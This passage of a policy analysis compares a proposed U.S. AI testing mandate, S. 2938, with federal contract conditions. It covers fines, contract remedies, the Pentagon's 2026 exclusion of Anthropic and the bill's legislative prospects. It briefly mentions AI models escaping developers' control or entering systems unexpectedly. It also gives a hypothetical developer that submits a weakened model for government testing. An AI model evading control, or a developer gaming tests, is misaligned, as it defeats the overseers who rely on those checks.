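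Federal contract terms may spread more easily to contractors' suppliers than to a developer's other customers. If hundreds of contractors ask the same developer for information about incidents and model changes, the developer might find it simpler to give every customer the same notices. It could instead write a separate federal agreement, which would take its lawyers some time but leave its commercial terms unchanged.

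Testing required by a federal contract would benefit other customers more readily than most contract terms do, provided that the government buys the same model as everyone else. Suppose a contract required Larch to give CAISI access to its model 30 days before public release. If testers found a serious flaw and Larch fixed it in the weights, every bank using the model would benefit, even if none had asked for a test. But a competitor that didn't want federal contracts could use those 30 days to launch first.

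## Fines compared with loss of government business

A developer that refused testing would face a fine under S. 2938, or the loss of federal sales under a contract condition. Which penalty is harsher depends on the developer's size and how much it sells to the government.

### A fine with no maximum and no named enforcer

Under Section 4(c), anyone who breaks the duty to take part or the release ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". The U.S. Senate text sets no maximum, names no enforcer and provides no procedure. It also does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or whether a company must have known that it was breaking the law.

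General federal law fills some of these gaps. 28 U.S.C. 2461 lets the government recover a civil fine through a civil lawsuit when Congress hasn't specified how to collect it. The Justice Department would normally bring the case, because it represents the government in court unless Congress provides otherwise. The Energy Secretary could ask for a lawsuit but couldn't impose the fine on Larch directly. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), Larch could have a jury decide whether it had broken the law, and a judge would then set the fine.

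This works only if the fine is civil. "Shall be fined" is common wording in criminal statutes, but the bill provides no prison term and doesn't mention intent, so a court would probably treat the fine as civil. If a court disagreed, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt and, under *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), prove to a jury how long it lasted.

The daily rate is a poor fit for open-weight releases, because people who downloaded the weights still have them after the developer complies. Suppose Larch publishes its model's weights on Monday without having joined the program, then joins on Tuesday and takes the weights off its website. It has arguably been in violation for one day, with a minimum fine of $1 million, or $2 million if the court counts the failure to join separately from the release. A judge could go far above the minimum, but the bill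 contains no guidance on when to do so.

The bill doesn't mention injunctions. The government could still ask a court to forbid a release. In *United States v. Republic Steel* (1960), which concerned industrial waste in a river, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an injunction that the statute at issue didn't expressly provide for. If a court refused, a rich company could treat the fine as the price of releasing its model.

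A company could argue that the law is too vague to enforce against it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator hadn't given them fair notice that brief nudity and isolated swearing broke its rules. The argument wouldn't help a large laboratory that ignored the program altogether, but it would be much stronger for a startup that couldn't tell whether its fine-tuning had "substantially" modified a large model. The Department could reduce the problem by publishing guidance before anyone sued.

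The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines may be a bigger obstacle. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler failed to report that he was taking $357,144 in lawful money out of the country. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government couldn't confiscate all of it because the loss was "grossly disproportional" to the offense. Failing to answer an Energy Department request is also a failure to give the government information. Most federal penalty laws set a maximum, so a judge can be lenient with a small firm that makes an honest mistake. S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million a day, so a judge who thought that was too much would have to find the fine unconstitutional. However, the Court has never settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies or whether a defendant's ability to pay matters.

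### What $1 million a day means to different companies

A company that stayed in violation for a year would owe at least $365 million. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A company of that size takes in about $192 million a day, so the minimum fine of $1 million a day would equal about 0.5 percent of its revenue.

A company with revenue of $50 million a year takes in about $137,000 a day. Each day's fine would exceed a week's revenue, and after 50 days the total would equal its revenue for the year. The bill could cover a company this small if it modified a larger developer's model.

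The table compares the bill's minimum with the maximum penalties in other laws.

| Penalty | Company with $70 billion in revenue | Company with $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, 30 days | At least $30 million (0.04% of annual revenue) | At least $30 million (60%) |
| S. 2938, one year | At least $365 million (0.5%) | At least $365 million (730%) |
| EU AI Act | Up to $2.1 billion (3%) | Up to €15 million |
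| California | Up to $1 million per violation | Same |
| New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same |

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission must consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, so it may impose much less. A company with $70 billion in annual turnover would have to violate S. 2938 for nearly six years before the minimum fines added up to the EU maximum. The state penalties are small for any large developer, and California's maximum for one violation equals the minimum for one day under S. 2938.

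The flat minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is hardest on the companies least able to pay it. The senators could replace it with a maximum based on revenue and list the factors a judge should weigh when setting the fine. That would expose OpenAI to a much larger penalty and give small firms less reason to challenge the law.

### Remedies under a contract

If testing were a condition of federal contracts, the government would have several remedies against a company that didn't comply.

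| Remedy | Who starts it | What the company loses | How the company contests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of award | Contracting officer | One contract | Protest to the agency, the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Termination | Contracting officer | The rest of one contract | Claim to the contracting officer, then an appeal to a contract board or the Court of Federal Claims |
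| Suspension or debarment | An official whom the agency designates | New federal awards, usually for up to three years after a debarment | Written response to the official, then a suit in federal district court |
| Supply chain exclusion | Head of an agency | Sales for that agency's systems, including through contractors | Petition to the D.C. Circuit or a suit in district court, depending on the statute |
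| False Claims Act suit | Justice Department or a whistleblower | Up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | Defense in court |

Refusing an award is the simplest remedy. If the Treasury asked for a CAISI report and Larch didn't supply one, the contracting officer could reject its bid. Before the bidding closed, Larch could protest that the requirement restricted competition without good reason, and the Government Accountability Office would normally decide within 100 days.

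Termination ends a contract that Larch already has. Debarment is broader because a decision by one agency applies across the executive branch. Its official purpose is to protect the government from irresponsible contractors, not to punish them. An official would struggle to justify debarment over one late test, but could justify it more easily if Larch had repeatedly refused testing.

The False Claims Act applies when a company lies to get paid by the government. Suppose Larch gives CAISI a weak version of its model, certifies that CAISI tested the version it is selling, and charges the Treasury $20 million. If a court found the model worthless to the Treasury, Larch could owe $60 million, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false invoice. The government would have to show that Larch knew the certification was false or was reckless about its truth. An employee who knew about the switch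 could bring the case and keep a share of the money, so this remedy depends less on officials' willingness to act.

The lie must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full despite knowing that a company broke a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. So an agency that kept buying Larch's model after learning about the switch would weaken its own case.

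### The Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic

The best recent evidence on exclusion from government business is the 2026 break with Anthropic by the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The dispute was over what the Department could do with Claude models after testing them, not over the testing itself. The Department and its cloud providers tested each model before using it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

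Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

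Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. GSA suspended access to Claude the same day, and the NNSA soon issued stop-work orders. GSA released a draft AI clause in March, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) interprets the clause's wording on lawful use as a response to the dispute.

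Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and courts have reached different results on the two. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found that the defense statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers sabotage by an adversary, not a disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Lin made her injunction permanent and refused to stay it even briefly, according to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government remained free to choose another supplier.

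Under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic (2026) filed its petition on 9 March. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority didn't require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon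 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the decision covers Defense Department work and doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects the court to agree. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and no decision had been reported by early December.

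If the majority's reading survives, it could help an agency exclude a developer that refused testing. The agency could argue that it could not know whether the developer had manipulated an untested model. Larch would still have a good case for a chance to respond before being excluded. The appeals court accepted a hearing afterward because it thought the Department needed to act quickly, and a missed test would rarely be so urgent.

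### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be more than five times a year's minimum fine under S. 2938. One partner reacted by switching to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

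Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The appeals court pointed to a reported valuation of over $900 billion when it questioned how much the exclusion had hurt the company's reputation.

Anthropic's growth doesn't show that exclusion is harmless. The full measures were in force for only 27 days before Judge Lin blocked them, so she gave the later growth little weight. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. A company with flat sales would have had much less to offset the loss.

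Anthropic's estimate also needs caution, because the company made it while asking a court for help and because part of the feared loss came from the legally unfounded ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Its direct agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $274,000 a day, which is roughly a quarter of the bill's minimum daily fine.

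A lawful exclusion would probably cost an amount between these figures, because it also affects sales through contractors. Federal contract rules forbid contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review notes that this may or may not cover an accounting tool that a contractor uses across its whole business. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the uncertainty.

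### When each sanction deters

Whether a sanction deters a company depends partly on what compliance would cost. Since bad results wouldn't block a release under S. 2938, a developer's main worry may be the security of its weights. Suppose Larch thinks that theft of its weights would cost it $5 billion, and that giving the government a copy raises the chance of theft by one percentage point. The expected cost of complying is $50 million, or 50 days of minimum fines, so Larch would save money by complying if it planned to sell the model for a year. If it thought the added risk was ten percentage points, the expected cost would be $500 million, and paying a year of minimum fines would be cheaper.

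Few companies would decide on that basis alone. Directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law can be personally liable to its shareholders, and banks may not want to buy a model that its developer is selling illegally. Even a small fine could therefore persuade a large developer to take part, if the government seemed likely to enforce it.

The threat of losing contracts deters a company only if it values federal business more than what the government asks it to give up. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, but the threat of exclusion didn't make it give up the last two. Testing is a much smaller demand, and Anthropic already accepts it voluntarily, so the threat would probably be enough to make most large vendors comply.

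A sanction that restricts commercial sales can work faster than the loss of government business. When the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, they agreed on guardrails within weeks and the administration lifted the restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The government's demands differed in the two disputes, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic had a stronger financial reason to settle when it couldn't sell those models to the public than when it was losing government customers.

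### Excluding a supplier that the government needs

Excluding a company also deprives the government of useful technology. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the Defense Department kept negotiating even after it had formally excluded the company. By April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

The Department missed its August deadline for removing Claude. Staff were still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Claude was part of Maven, the Department's main platform for organizing intelligence, and Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said such tools are "not just plug and play". The Department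 announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

So the government can exclude a leading developer, but doing so took about seven months even with Google, OpenAI and xAI available as alternatives. The threat of exclusion would be less believable if only one company had a model that the military needed, and that model might also be the one that most needed testing. Debarment rules already let an agency head keep buying from a debarred company for a compelling reason.

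A fine avoids this difficulty because the government can penalize a company and keep using its model. But officials must still be willing to sue a supplier they depend on, and S. 2938 lets nobody else bring the case. If they did sue, the company would owe more each day until it complied.

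## Whether a mandate can pass, compared with a contract condition

To become law, S. 2938 needs a committee vote, 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. It didn't get past the committee in its first 14 months. Federal officials could write a testing condition into contracts without any of those votes, but until January 2029 they will work for a president who opposes mandatory AI rules.

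### From introduction to the sponsors' letter

Blumenthal was the bill's only cosponsor for almost six months. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined him on 19 March 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that she chaired a subcommittee and might have enough influence to get the bill considered in the Commerce Committee, though industry opposition could still stop it. In June she was the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill doesn't appear to have a House companion, although the same two senators' chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, has one, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

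Sen. Marsha Blackburn also included the program in her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she released on 18 March as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a title that would create the same evaluation program in the Energy Department, require developers to take part, and bar deployment until they complied. Another title would let agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The draft therefore combined a testing mandate with a contract condition, although the condition did not concern dangerous capabilities.

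Blackburn was working with the White House on the draft, according to a source cited in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The draft covered so much else that this doesn't show the White House accepted mandatory testing. It would also have ended websites' legal protection for their users' posts and ruled out a fair-use defense for training AI on copyrighted work. These provisions won her the support of music companies and child-safety groups. However, Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that the core provisions would damage American technological leadership, citing examples that included the copyright rule and having the Energy Department study nationalization. The text was still a discussion draft in late April, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

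In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. In the letter, which Solender obtained, they warned that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". The timing was good because current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears about the companies' products, which also drew attention to several other AI bills. But the House was about to leave until after the election.

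### Committee control

A committee's chair decides which bills get a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Senator Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee the whole time it had S. 2938. Less than three weeks before the bill was referred to the committee, he published a "light-touch" plan for AI and a draft bill to create a regulatory sandbox, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). A sandbox typically lets companies test products under relaxed rules, which is close to the opposite of what Hawley wanted.

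Cruz did not oppose every safety rule, however. By September 2026 he was negotiating with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune over a bill on catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Hawley's bill was therefore competing with one that the committee's chair was helping to write and that might also have produced compulsory testing.

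The talks produced no agreed text before the election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told the reporters he was frustrated that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need votes from 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In September 2026 Republicans held 53 seats, so even with every Democrat's support, S. 2938 would have needed 13 Republicans, and it had two.

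Senators can skip this step if nobody objects, but somebody usually does when the subject is contested, as happened with Warner's 45-day access bill in September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try the same procedure with a much milder bill, which would require an AI "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and reports that he thought the same was probably true of the lame-duck session.

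Some AI measures can get sixty votes in the Senate. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. But higher electricity costs are a familiar local complaint, and a senator can vote to prevent them without deciding whether a model might escape its developer's control.

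### The House

Speaker Mike Johnson signaled before the September recess that the House would not act on AI until after the election, and he warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". He then canceled a day of votes and sent members home early. That week, ten representatives from both parties asked him to take up AI legislation immediately, arguing that the House could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, among the signatories.

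Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill much closer to Hawley's, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill uses a different agency from S. 2938 and lets that agency's findings affect a release, so it isn't a companion bill. It still shows that compulsory testing has some support from both parties in the House.

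### The veto and the White House accord

On 14 September, President Trump wrote on social media that fears of AI destroying humanity were "a HOAX". The same day he said existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. A Republican senator who voted for a mandate would have taken a political risk for a bill that was unlikely to become law.

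Republicans gained another answer to public concern on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Johnson attended the closed-door meeting, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk. After another meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027, CNA reported. The companies also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

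These dates make the accord more concrete than it was in September, and an outside auditor may well catch something a company's own staff missed. But the accord still involves no government testers, and it covers only the companies that chose to sign, which can abandon it without paying a fine.

The signing of the accord can't have caused the Senate talks to fail, because Everett and Gold had published their report on the standstill early that morning. The White House may have discussed the accord with senators beforehand. But the president's opposition more plausibly explains both events, since it made a voluntary agreement easy to reach and a law hard to pass.

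### The arguments over a mandate

Supporters' best argument is that companies decide how far voluntary oversight goes. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups welcomed companies' recent promises of transparency, but said these would not be enough without binding federal standards. They asked for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which would go further than S. 2938. Gottheimer said private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

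Parts of the industry also wanted a law. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company that supports legislation in general can still oppose a bill that would let officials demand its model weights.

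Opponents mostly cite competition with China. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged concerns about AI but said the United States must keep innovating so as not to "fall behind China". She has some grounds for worry, because S. 2938's duties would be easy to enforce against American laboratories but hard to enforce against the Chinese company Moonshot. An official could also delay an American launch by repeatedly asking for materials.

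But the competition argument is much stronger against an approval regime than against compulsory testing, since a developer that cooperated with the Energy Department could release its model whatever the results. Competition can also be a reason to legislate. In their August letter, five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models give customers a reason to switch to Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. Customers could plan around a published statute with deadlines more easily than around a phone call from the White House. S. 2938's sponsors could make that case convincingly only if the bill set deadlines for the Department.

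State preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, divides Congress differently. The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft would have blocked states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks. Companies want preemption because they prefer one set of rules to several, and the pressure for it is growing. California recently enacted two more AI safety laws, covering audits and independent assessments, according to IAPP. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Some conservatives dislike preemption too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" when Obernolte's draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

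S. 2938 doesn't expressly override state laws. This avoids a fight over preemption but leaves its sponsors with little to offer the industry, because developers would take on a new federal duty and keep all their state ones. If Hawley and Blumenthal added preemption to win Republican votes, they would probably lose Democratic support.

Hawley has moved toward liability. In a *Washington Post* article in late September, he proposed making companies and users pay when they recklessly design or deploy AI agents that cause harm. The following month, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on agents. Hawley predicted that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models if they knew they could be held liable. Liability doesn't require a new testing program, a budget for evaluators or the handover of model weights, so it avoids several of the objections to S. 2938.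 It also fits the Republican preference for holding wrongdoers responsible rather than licensing businesses in advance.

Liability is a weak substitute for testing when the harm is very large. A company that causes $500 billion in damage can't pay for it, and nobody can compensate people who have died. Hawley hasn't dropped the testing bill, since he asked for a vote on it only two weeks before the article. But a senator has limited time and influence, and his most recent proposal as of October would take effect after an accident.

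### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. S. 2938 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce it under a new number. The table shows how the bill's chances would change, assuming every Democrat voted for it.

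| Hurdle | September 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Committee | Cruz chairs | Cantwell in line to chair |
| 60 votes in the Senate | 13 Republicans needed | 4 Republicans needed |
| House | Johnson planned no action before the election | Democratic majority |
| President | Trump opposed | Trump opposed |
| Two-thirds to override a veto | 20 Republican senators needed | 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives needed |

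The first three hurdles would be much easier to clear. Hawley would presumably be one of the four Republicans, so a mandate could plausibly reach the president's desk. The last two hurdles are the problem, because eleven Republican senators would have to vote for the bill and then vote again to override their own president's veto.

A new majority might also prefer a different bill. According to the National Law Review, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for audits before release, enforceable safety standards written by NIST, and compulsory incident reports. Her committee oversees NIST but not the Energy Department, so she has little reason to give the program to Energy. However, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes her as wanting the national laboratories, along with experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security,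 to lead the testing of frontier models. As a compromise, Hawley and Blumenthal could add their duty to participate to her bill and let the Commerce Department run the program with the laboratories' help.

Democrats disagree about what to do first, and they differ over licensing, liability and taxes on AI. Some want a select committee to coordinate the work, but several incoming chairs have resisted that idea to protect their own committees' authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cruz said in the same report that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

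Public opinion gives supporters of a testing mandate limited help. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring asked about AI and data centers together, and 56 percent of voters rated them a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. An October survey cited by the National Law Review is better evidence, because 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but it doesn't show how many would choose testing over liability or incident reports.

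Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. But according to the National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident. The second forecast seems more realistic for a standalone mandate, because Mills' optimism depends partly on Democrats attaching AI rules to budget or defense bills.

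Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill, which Obernolte had helped write, before they lost their majority. The bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about nine times its recent budget. A bill passed in late December would need Trump's cooperation more than usual, because if Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to consider a bill run out, he can block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress cannot override him.

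### The contract route

The executive branch can change contract terms quickly. GSA published its draft AI clause in March 2026, and the final version took effect seven months later, in October. S. 2938 gained one cosponsor over the same period.

A contract condition imposed quickly through a class deviation can also be removed quickly, because the deviation rests on a memo that another memo can withdraw. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as S. 2938. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The reporting requirement wasn't a contract condition, but a contract condition created by executive policy would be just as vulnerable to a change of president.

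Vendors can also weaken a contract condition without waiting for an election. After they objected to GSA's March draft, the agency narrowed the final clause considerably. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described large technology companies pitching ideas so they could keep receiving federal contracts. Vendors have an unusually good chance to influence contract terms because officials negotiate with the companies whose products they want to buy.

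The contract route is therefore easier legally than politically. Trump could order agencies to buy only models that CAISI had tested, and the June executive order wouldn't stop him, because its disclaimer covers licensing but not purchasing rules. But his administration's hardest contract fight was with Anthropic, over removing the developer's restrictions. Trump considers AI fears a hoax, so he has little reason to make testing a condition of sale, except perhaps to protect the government's own networks.

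Congress could write the condition itself and put it in the annual defense authorization bill. Vetoing that bill is difficult because it authorizes military pay and programs that both parties support. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal websites' protection from liability, and Congress overrode him within ten days. A mandate on all developers could go in the same bill, but a contract condition fits better because the Armed Services committees already write rules for defense contractors. The commerce committees would probably claim jurisdiction over a duty that applied to every developer.

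*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill. The AI provisions lawmakers were trying to add in November concerned chip exports to China, which both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to restrict. By early December there were no reports of an effort to add S. 2938 or a testing condition. The 2028 bill, which a Democratic Congress will write during 2027, looks like a better opportunity.

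*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the Defense Secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, accompanied by voluntary guidance. If senators from both parties start with requirements this modest even for companies that have chosen to work for the military, a condition covering all of a contractor's models may be nearly as hard to pass as a mandate.

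### Whether an easier step helps or hurts

A contract condition could make a later mandate easier to pass. CAISI would gain staff and practice, and Congress would see what testing costs and how often it delays a launch. If Larch had accepted tests to keep its Treasury contract, it might want the law to impose the same tests on a competitor that sells only to banks. Opponents would find it harder to claim that testing ruins companies if the largest ones had already been tested for two years.

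The restrictions on Huawei followed roughly this course, expanding in three years from federal business to the whole market. They began with Section 889, the 2019 condition on federal contractors. In 2020 Congress made the equipment covered by that section part of the basis for a list kept by the Federal Communications Commission, and in 2021 it told the commission to stop approving new equipment on the list for sale to anyone in the United States.

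The precedent is encouraging for supporters, but Huawei was a foreign company with little support in Congress, where American AI developers have far more influence. Cybersecurity may be a closer comparison, because its rules applied to American companies. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet a NIST security standard since the end of 2017, but Congress has never extended it to companies in general.

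A contract condition could also take away the urgency of passing a mandate. Legislators could point to it as proof that they had acted, and a president could point to it as a reason to veto something stronger. The largest developers would already be tested, and the public would never have heard of the companies that weren't.

So far, weaker measures don't seem to have satisfied the people who wanted a mandate. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill a year after CAISI's first testing agreements, and Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs six weeks after the accord. But these legislators' support for a mandate was never in doubt. Passing one next year would take votes from four Republican senators, or 11 to override a Trump veto, and nobody knows how many of those senators would settle for a contract condition.

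The order of events may also matter less than whether officials do the preparatory work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a blueprint for federal AI rules published by OpenAI. It argued that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence, in which audits and a "procurement gate" depend on prerequisites that the text doesn't state. An agency can't refuse to buy untested models until someone can test them. The $100 million a year for CAISI would therefore help with either route, and a contract condition adopted without such money might create long queues that discredit testing.

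A mandate would be most at risk if Congress adopted a contract condition and, in return for the industry's support, barred states from requiring their own tests. Developers with no federal sales would then face no compulsory testing, and the industry would have the preemption it wanted without accepting a general duty to test. A condition without such a bar would leave states free to act, so the industry would still have one of its main reasons for wanting a federal law.
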